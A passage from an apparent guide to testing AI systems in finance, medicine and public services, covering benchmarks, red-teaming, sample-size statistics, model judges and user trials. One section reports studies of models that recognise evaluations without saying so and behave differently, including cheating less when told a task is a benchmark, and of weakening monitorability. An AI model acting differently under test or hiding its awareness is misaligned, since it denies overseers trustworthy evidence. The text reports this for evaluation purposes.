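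Finance has fewer benchmarks that test conduct as well as knowledge. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns breaches of the professional codes of financial analysts, American doctors and American lawyers into requests. In one, a user asks how best to present only the profitable years in a performance report. A model should refuse every request in the benchmark, Trident-Bench. All three expert annotators had to agree that a request broke the code, and the annotation cost more than $18,000. Two models then scored each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full help).

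Several models with extra training in law or finance did worst. The finance model FS-LLaMA often helped with improper requests, whereas the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually refused. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is too dated to use for choosing a supplier. But the results give a bank good reason to repeat the safety tests after retraining a model on its own documents.

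Trident-Bench has weaknesses that matter to a buyer. Hui and colleagues report average scores, and an average of 1.2 could come from a model that hedges slightly in a fifth of its replies or from one that refuses 95% of requests and fully helps with the other 5%. The unanimity rule also removed the borderline requests, which financial advisers probably get more often than open requests for help with deception. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, though the researchers checked for this with harmless requests and saw no clear rise in needless refusals.

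FinanceBench, from 2023, tests knowledge with questions about companies' published accounts. In its first results, GPT-4 Turbo with document search answered 81% of a sample of 150 questions incorrectly or not at all. That result is now only of historical interest. Even a model that reads accounts perfectly could recommend an unsuitable investment.

| Benchmark | Size | Task | How a case scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
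| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations, 48,562 criteria | Reply to a patient or health professional | Share of available points |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 cases | Reply to a clinician's query | Share of points, adjusted for length |
| PhysicianBench | 100 cases, 670 checkpoints | Work in a medical-record system | Pass only if every checkpoint passes |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 cases, 75,000 criteria | Reply to a patient or professional in Chinese | No credit below a threshold |
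| NOHARM | 100 cases | Recommend what to do for a patient | Severity of possible harm |
| Trident-Bench | 911 finance, 887 law and 837 medical requests | Refuse an improper request | From 1 (refusal) to 5 (full help) |
| FinanceBench | 10,231 questions | Answer from company accounts | Correct, incorrect or no answer |

Benefits agencies can reuse much less of this list because entitlement rules differ between countries and often change from year to year. An agency will usually have to write its own test cases.

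### Written policy in financial decisions

A bank that needs a model's decisions to follow its policy may simply put the policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, tested how well this works in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, 300 invented banking cases, each listing a risk score, an amount of money, any warning flags and how complete the file was. The model had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and explain why.

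In one version, the model had only the written policy. In the other, software outside the model also applied fixed rules, such as declining any case with a money-laundering flag and a risk score above 0.7. The software also checked the model's reasons and drew up the options the model chose from. Accuracy was 42% with the written policy alone and 91% with the added software.

The researchers also checked whether deferrals gave the human reviewer useful information. For example, "Further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation" sounds compliant but doesn't identify which document the reviewer should ask for. With the written policy alone, 27% of deferrals were uninformative in this way, compared with 7% with the added software.

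Both results somewhat overstate how well the fixed rules performed. The answer key was also a set of rules that used the same risk scores. The rules' own deferrals counted as perfectly explained by construction, while about 41% of the deferrals that the model wrote were still empty. The 27% also comes from very few deferrals, perhaps ten judging by the reported margin of error, and was not statistically significantly different from 7%.

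The evidence is better for incomplete files. When the researchers removed information from the cases, 45% of deferrals were empty with the written policy and 9% with the added software, a significant difference. Accuracy was poor in both versions, at 33% and 39%. A test that scored only the decisions would have shown little difference between them, so a bank should score the reasons separately. It also seems wise to use ordinary code for any rule that programmers can express exactly, and leave the model only the cases that need judgement. The experiment used one old model and a few hundred invented cases, so it can't prove that this works everywhere, but a bank could repeat it cheaply with its own policy.

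### Red-teaming

Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to beat the system. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety testing, treats accurate and fluent text as necessary but not sufficient, and includes stable behaviour under attack in its definition of safety. Red-teaming tests this directly, with people or programs acting as attackers.

A red team first has to decide what its attacker can do. Natanzi and Tang distinguish, among others, a user who can only type messages, an outsider who controls a document that the system will later read, and an insider with access to the system's settings. At a bank, these could be a customer, someone who sends an invoice, and an employee. A system that resists attacks from a customer may still follow instructions in an invoice, so a red-team report should state which attackers the team played.

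The usual measure of a simulated attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a forbidden result. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker can try 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The definition of success matters just as much. For a chatbot, success may mean producing a forbidden sentence, but for an agent that pays invoices, the team should check whether money moved.

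In *Red Teaming ChatGPT in Medicine* (Chang et al., 2025), clinicians and engineers put 376 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers judged about a fifth of the 1,504 replies inappropriate, for reasons that included safety, accuracy, privacy and bias. *Uncovering the Vulnerability of Large Language Models in the Financial Domain* (Cheng, Jin et al., 2025) reports attempts to get nine models to help breach financial regulations. About 93% of the attempts succeeded.

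The medical team tried many realistic questions, while the financial team used a method designed to succeed, so their results don't show that financial systems are nearly five times as vulnerable. Both teams also tested models that are now old. Red-team figures are most useful for comparing a product before and after a repair, against the same attackers. Even then, the team needs some new attacks, because developers may have fixed only the weaknesses that the old ones exposed.

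Some failures can occur without a skilled attacker. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González reran each banking case with the same facts presented differently. The decision changed in 33% of cases with the written policy alone and in 26% with the added software. An applicant who described a loan well could benefit without meaning to cheat.

### Leaked, saturated and unrepresentative tests

Anyone can download HealthBench, so developers can train models on it. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for instance, describes training on 2,000 of its 5,000 conversations. The researchers kept another 2,500 for testing, so their comparison is fair. But a model trained on these conversations has learned what HealthBench's physicians reward, and its score becomes a weaker guide to how it would handle other medical questions. Test items can also spread across the web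 and end up in training data by accident. Buyers usually can't see what a supplier trained on.

Natanzi and Tang include private, held-out evaluations among the defences. A hospital can build one from its own records, but if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives the questions each time the hospital runs a test. The contract should therefore forbid training on the questions, and the hospital should replace some of the cases every year. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Having an independent tester hold the set would solve part of that problem.

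A benchmark can also become too easy to separate the leading models, because they all score near the top. This is called saturation, and it happened to MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, on which Google's Med-Gemini reached 91% as early as 2024. When scores are near the maximum, some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Harder subsets of questions help for a while, and stricter scoring, as in PhysicianBench, may help for longer.

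Saturation matters less to a hospital than to a company that wants to advertise the best model, because the hospital can still use an easy test to check that an update hasn't broken anything. But a score of 99% may be far too low. At one dangerous omission per hundred notes, a hospital that writes 50 discharge notes a day would produce one every two days on average.

I find it harder to dismiss the complaint that benchmark cases are unlike real ones.

 

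According to *Medmarks*, a language model wrote most of the HealthBench conversations from scenarios that physicians had listed. Real patients ramble, contradict themselves and forget to mention important medication. One alternative, described in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), is to take real conversations from an earlier product, remove identifying details and run them through the new model. A benefits agency could do the same with old enquiries. These would exclude people who never contacted the agency, and users might have written something different if the new model had been answering. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether a model that scores well also performs well with human users.

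### Model judges

A model judge can share the errors of the model it marks. If both learned the same outdated dose from the same websites, the judge will approve the mistake. HealthBench relies on a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and compares its marks with physicians' marks. ClinConsensus uses two judges, one of them trained under physicians' supervision, and Trident-Bench averages the scores of two models from different companies.

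A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each judge misses 10% of dangerous omissions. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same omission only 1% of the time. If they learned the same wrong facts, that figure may be close to 10%, and their agreement will give false reassurance.

People therefore need to mark a random subsample, including replies that the judge passed. Suppose the judge passes 950 of 1,000 discharge notes. Doctors re-mark a random 100 of those and find four with dangerous omissions, which suggests about 38 bad notes among the 950. Doctors who looked only at the 50 failed notes would have missed them. The next chapter explains how to correct a score for such errors and how large the subsample must be.

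Judges may also reward long answers, which tend to satisfy more criteria. *InclusionMed* cites evidence of this, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. However, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* found almost no link between length and HealthBench scores among its own models (correlations of at most 0.08). The effect seems to vary with the models and the criteria, so testers should measure it on their own test set.

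### Models that suspect a test

Scripted tests, benchmarks and simulated attacks all rely on a system behaving the same way in testing as in real use. An agent that pays invoices might pass 500 tests because the model detects that they are tests, and the bank would then know little about how the agent will handle real invoices.

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI published this finding with others on 2 December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and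 colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

Testers often learn from a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

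It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such suspicion has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

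In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the reverse of the obvious fear, that models behave better when they are being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its belief about what the test measured did matter, since naming the right objective and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

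An informal experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task. The two findings may also be compatible, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

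For banks and hospitals, a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results more than others. A model that doesn't know about a drug interaction still won't know about it if it suspects a test, although it might take more care. Suspicion is more likely to distort tests of conduct, such as whether an agent respects a spending limit or refuses an improper request. The blunt requests in Trident-Bench are probably easy to recognise as a test.

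*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less weight. A bank can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real invoices and customer records. After release, it can also compare the test results with logs of similar decisions, as OpenAI has begun to do.

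## How many test cases are enough

The number of test cases determines which failure rates testers can rule out. Suppose the hospital's tool drafts discharge notes for 300 random past admissions, and doctors find that no note omits a change of medicine. A tool that omits a change in one note out of 200 would produce the same result about 22% of the time.

### What a clean run shows

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of cases. Each case passes with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, so that a failure in one gives no information about the others, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is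 small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The hospital's 300 clean notes therefore support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 100. Stronger claims quickly become expensive:

| Upper bound on failure rate | Clean cases needed | Failures a day it still allows, at 10,000 conversations a day | Hours of marking, at ten minutes a case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
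| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 | 5,000 |

A bank should base the number of test cases on how much harm it can tolerate. If its chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and the bank can accept one serious failure a month, the acceptable rate is one in 300,000 conversations. Under the rule of three, the bank would need about 900,000 test cases without a serious failure.

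Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets the same counts and applies them to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model's failure rate is below 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of passing every request in the set. Kaur still sees a use for benchmarks when failures are more common. If failures occur about once in 100 requests, 299 cases are enough, and seven of the eight test suites in the review are at least that large.

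Requiring zero failures often rejects good products. A tool that fails once in 2,000 cases has half the failure rate of a 1 in 1,000 claim, yet it would get through 2,995 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can allow one failure if they use about 4,740 cases, or two if they use about 6,300, as long as they set the number of allowed failures in advance, like any pass mark. After a repair, they need new cases, just as red teams need new attacks.

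The bound also applies only to the kind of cases the testers sampled. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

### Separate claims for separate groups

If 2% of a benefits agency's claimants write in a minority language, a random sample of 3,000 enquiries will include about 60 from them. If the system handles all 3,000 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% for claimants as a whole but about 5% for that group.

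To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of five languages, the agency needs 2,995 clean cases per language, or 14,975 in total. That is still too few to keep the overall risk of passing a product that should fail at 5%. Each claim carries up to a 5% risk, so the chance of at least one mistake across five claims could reach 25%. Testing each language at 99% confidence brings the overall risk back to at most 5%, but requires 4,603 clean cases per language, or 23,015 in total.

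Using the same number of test cases for each language won't necessarily give equal results. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) describes attempts to certify a confidence level above which a system's errors are acceptably rare. With 500 labelled requests per language, one commercial system passed in every random split of the data for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer.

An agency that deliberately tests more cases from small groups must correct for this when it reports an overall failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) weights each class of cases by how often it occurs in use. Suppose half the test cases come from a minority that makes up 2% of real cases, and these fail 4% of the time, while the rest fail 0.5% of the time. The raw average is 2.25%, but the rate in real use would be about 0.57%. The agency should also publish the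 minority's 4% failure rate.

### Error bars when some cases fail

Most products fail some cases, and testers then report a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test cases as a random sample of all the cases testers might have used. If a product passes a share s of n independent cases, the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from sample to sample, is √(s(1 − s)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A score of 91% on 300 cases has an interval from about 88% to 94%, so the hospital still can't be sure that the tool meets a pass mark of 90%.

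This formula breaks down for small samples and rare failures. If a system passes every test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to fail, so testers need the rule of three. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals unreliable for tests of a few hundred items or fewer.

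Comparing two versions of a product can take more test cases than checking one version against a limit. In Miller's example, a tester needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. This assumes that both versions answer the same questions and that the tester analyses the difference on each one, which cancels out some of the variation in difficulty. Rarer failures require more cases. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each version if the tester compares only the overall rates.

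### Why 3,000 answers may be worth 545 cases

The agency can easily get more test cases by having a language model reword the existing ones. If it writes 300 scenarios and the model paraphrases each one ten times, it has 3,000 questions. But a chatbot that has the wrong rule about savings will probably get all ten paraphrases of the savings question wrong, so the ten results contain little more information than one.

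Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per scenario and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a scenario. ρ is 0 if the paraphrases fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 3,000 / 5.5 = 545 independent cases. More paraphrases would add little, because at this correlation 300 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 600 independent cases, however many times the agency rewords them.

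Real benchmarks can be much worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule, and results on variants of the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. The whole benchmark is therefore worth only about 130 independent cases, and the margin of error on a typical score grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. Because the effect varies this much between benchmarks, testers have to measure the correlation.

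Testers can't measure the correlation between failures in a run that has none. They could use the correlation from an earlier version that did fail, although Kaur warns that putting a number of cases reduced to account for correlation into a formula like 3/n gives only an approximation. The safe choice is to count scenarios. For the agency's 300 scenarios, this gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/300, or 1 in 100.

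Repeated runs of one question are not independent cases either. They average out the randomness in the model's replies but don't make the set of questions more representative. In one of Miller's examples, where questions vary evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. The hospital's five runs of 400 cases in the previous chapter therefore count as only 400 cases.

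Cases from one source may also share its peculiarities. If the hospital collected 3,000 notes from one ward, it still could not measure how much the tool's performance varies between wards. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* recommends planning the number of sources as well as the number of questions.

Published reports often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the report on Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The report lists four harmful results among 328 prompts, but five replies were sampled for each prompt. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful replies, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. The unit matters even more for agents. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate that ten clean trials at each of four steps can support a safety claim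 covering 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

These calculations assume that the marking is right, and model judges make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, the share of good replies that it passes. The flagged replies are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

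observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 2% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The true failure rate is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In that case, 10,000 replies would contain about 112 real failures. The judge would catch about 101 of them, miss 11, and flag 99 good replies, so about half of its 200 flags would be false alarms.

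When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.98, the corrected rate in this example would be zero. People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by marking some replies themselves, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this in their interval. Even with 500 good and 100 bad replies marked, their variance formula would give an interval from almost zero to about 2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. At exactly 1, the judge flags good and bad replies equally often.

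*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. Marking discharge notes is a different task, but a judge with that specificity would wrongly flag 3.2% of good notes. If it flagged only 2% of all notes, the formula would give a negative failure rate. A negative rate means that the judge's error rates have changed or that the estimate mostly reflects chance.

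For rare failures, it is probably better to have doctors check all 200 notes the judge flagged and to measure the judge's sensitivity separately with planted errors. If the doctors confirm 101 failures and the judge catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the estimated total is 101/0.90, or about 112 failures. Doctors then mark 200 notes instead of 10,000, but the estimate assumes that the judge catches real errors as often as planted ones.

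Re-marking some of the passed notes, as in the previous chapter, tests that assumption. That chapter's sample of 100 had four bad notes, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Finding 16 in a sample of 400 would narrow the range to about 2% to 6%. Asking the same judge to rate the notes again is a poor substitute. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same judge were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

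### Covering combinations of circumstances

A random sample may miss rare combinations, such as a self-employed widow who asks about housing support in her second language. Suppose the agency lists six factors (language, age group, household, work, benefit and type of question) with four values each. Testing every combination would take 4⁶ = 4,096 cases. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer. The six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 240 pairs of values in total. Each test case covers 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen cases can cover all 240.

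This is called pairwise testing, and it works because most software faults depend on few factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that in one NASA application, 67% of failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three. It also warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, and considers it insufficient for critical software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a fault that needed four conditions at once: a dose given on demand, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery. With four values per factor, 20 cases have at most an 8% chance of including any particular combination of four values. The agency could cover every combination of three values with 64 cases.

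That evidence comes from ordinary software, where a fault usually appears every time its conditions occur. A language model's fault may appear in only one reply out of twenty, in which case the agency needs to run the same combination 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Users also have circumstances that nobody listed as a factor. The 20 cases are not a random sample, so passing them all gives no bound on the failure rate in real use. The agency therefore needs pairwise cases to find faults and random cases to estimate how often claimants will meet them.

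### What testing alone cannot establish

Aircraft engineers found decades ago that some failure rates are too low to measure in practice by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take, on average, about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

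Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some time without failure should give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. In the bank's case, 3,000 test conversations without a failure would leave about an even chance of a failure in the next 3,000, which is less than a third of the first day's conversations. Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistics can't solve this problem because there is too little evidence.

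Evidence other than test results helps less than one might hope. If a supplier's last ten products all met the standard, one formula gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting it. Adding a backup system improves reliability, but multiplying the two systems' failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail, because inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

Banks and hospitals rarely need aircraft-level reliability, and testing can realistically support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 cases. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Language-model products partly fit this exception, because a supplier can run thousands of test conversations at once. But as Butler and Finelli point out, somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right. At ten minutes a case, one doctor would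 need about three years to mark enough cases without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

### Ways around the limit

Littlewood and Strigini mainly recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that ruled out assuming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safety systems. Similarly, a hospital can keep a tool out of the wards where an omission is most dangerous.

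Independent safeguards can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose a bank's payment agent handles 2,995 cases without a wrong payment, and a separate check written in ordinary code blocks all of 299 planted wrong payments. The bank can then be 95% confident that the agent gets at most about 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, and 95% confident that the check misses at most 1 wrong payment in 100. Together, these limits mean that at most about 1 payment in 100,000 is wrong and gets through. Testing the agent alone would take about 300,000 cases without a wrong payment to support that claim. Confidence in the combined limit is 90% rather than 95%, because either of the two limits could be wrong, and the planted payments must resemble the agent's real mistakes.

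Proof can also reduce the number of test cases needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) divides a program's inputs into a part that software can prove safe and a remainder that testers must sample. If a bank can prove that fixed rules handle 99% of requests correctly, 299 test cases from the other 1% with no failures support a claim that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Evidence can keep accumulating after release. At 10,000 conversations a day, three days without a failure provide as much evidence as 30,000 passed test cases. But any failures during that time affect customers, harms that nobody notices count as successes, and the count restarts with each new model version.

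Some newer methods get more information from each test question. An ordinary test will almost always miss a harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad reply to each question, then uses the distribution of the highest probabilities to predict the worst risk among a larger number of questions. Its forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to reliably predict the worst risks in the other 70%. Both methods assume that future questions will resemble the test questions, so a benefits agency would have to test again whenever its rules change.

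## Experiments with the people who use the systems

A system with a low failure rate can still do harm if people leave out important facts when they ask it for help, or ignore a good answer and accept a bad one. Researchers can measure this with a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without the system. A large difference between the two groups is then probably due to the system. Some trials also run the system alone on the same cases, to see how much worse it performs when people use it.

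### Patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

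When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

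The transcripts suggest that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. When a model did mention a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

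The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Benchmarks would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues chose 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions from the MedQA dataset. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions, but people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and struggled with different scenarios than real people did. They also behaved too uniformly, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

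The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than they did, or much less carefully. The scenarios covered common conditions that people can look up easily, which probably helped the control group. All three models date from 2024.

Most other research on chatbots for patients uses weaker measures. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a September 2026 review, covers studies of people who use chatbots to decide how urgently they need care. In those studies, the evidence on whether people follow the advice came largely from what they said they would do. The review also cites evidence that chatbots did not consistently give suitable guidance in emergencies.

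*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 uses of Symptomate, a free online symptom checker. It relies on what users said they intended to do, so even a sample this large doesn't show what they did. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a conversational version, so any difference in results may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

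### Clinicians

Doctors should be better than patients at judging a model's answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The experiment took place in late 2023 with 50 US-trained doctors, of whom 24 were still in specialist training, according to the technology news site eWeek. Half used only their usual reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

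GPT-4 was more useful for decisions about treatment and further tests. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 practising physicians, those who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so a doctor and a model working together don't always do worse than the model.

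These averages don't show what happens when the model is wrong. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with doctors who had taken a course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

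Doctors who received the planted errors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the first group's accuracy on the other three was about 23 percentage points lower. Training and the freedom to reject advice were evidently not enough to prevent the errors from lowering accuracy.

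Both groups in the trial had AI, one with bad advice and the other with good advice, yet AI-Rx attributes the drop to AI exposure. Without a third group working unaided, the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no model. It may also underestimate the danger in ordinary work. Doctors who see three errors in six cases have a chance to become suspicious, but they may have stopped looking for errors if they see only one a month.

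A hospital could use the same design to test a safeguard. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a nudge meant to make doctors check unreliable advice more closely. Seventy-two physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three. A hospital choosing between two warning messages could show each to half its doctors and count how many planted errors each group catches.

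### Lenders

Researchers can study loan decisions by changing one fact about an applicant and keeping everything else the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving one of three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

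The gaps were wider for applicants with weak credit. At a credit score one standard deviation below average, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost the borrower about $35,700 more over 30 years. The models' higher rates for Black borrowers had no apparent basis in risk. In a separate sample of real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, and the rates that real lenders charged showed no racial gap after the researchers accounted for credit risk.

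All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher rates for Black applicants. The approval gap varied much more between models, partly because Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone. A bank that tested only approvals would have found nothing wrong with those two models.

Bowen and colleagues then changed GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. In one version, they added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In another, they told the model to comply with fair-lending law. They also tried applications that didn't state the applicant's race but included a name or city that suggested it.

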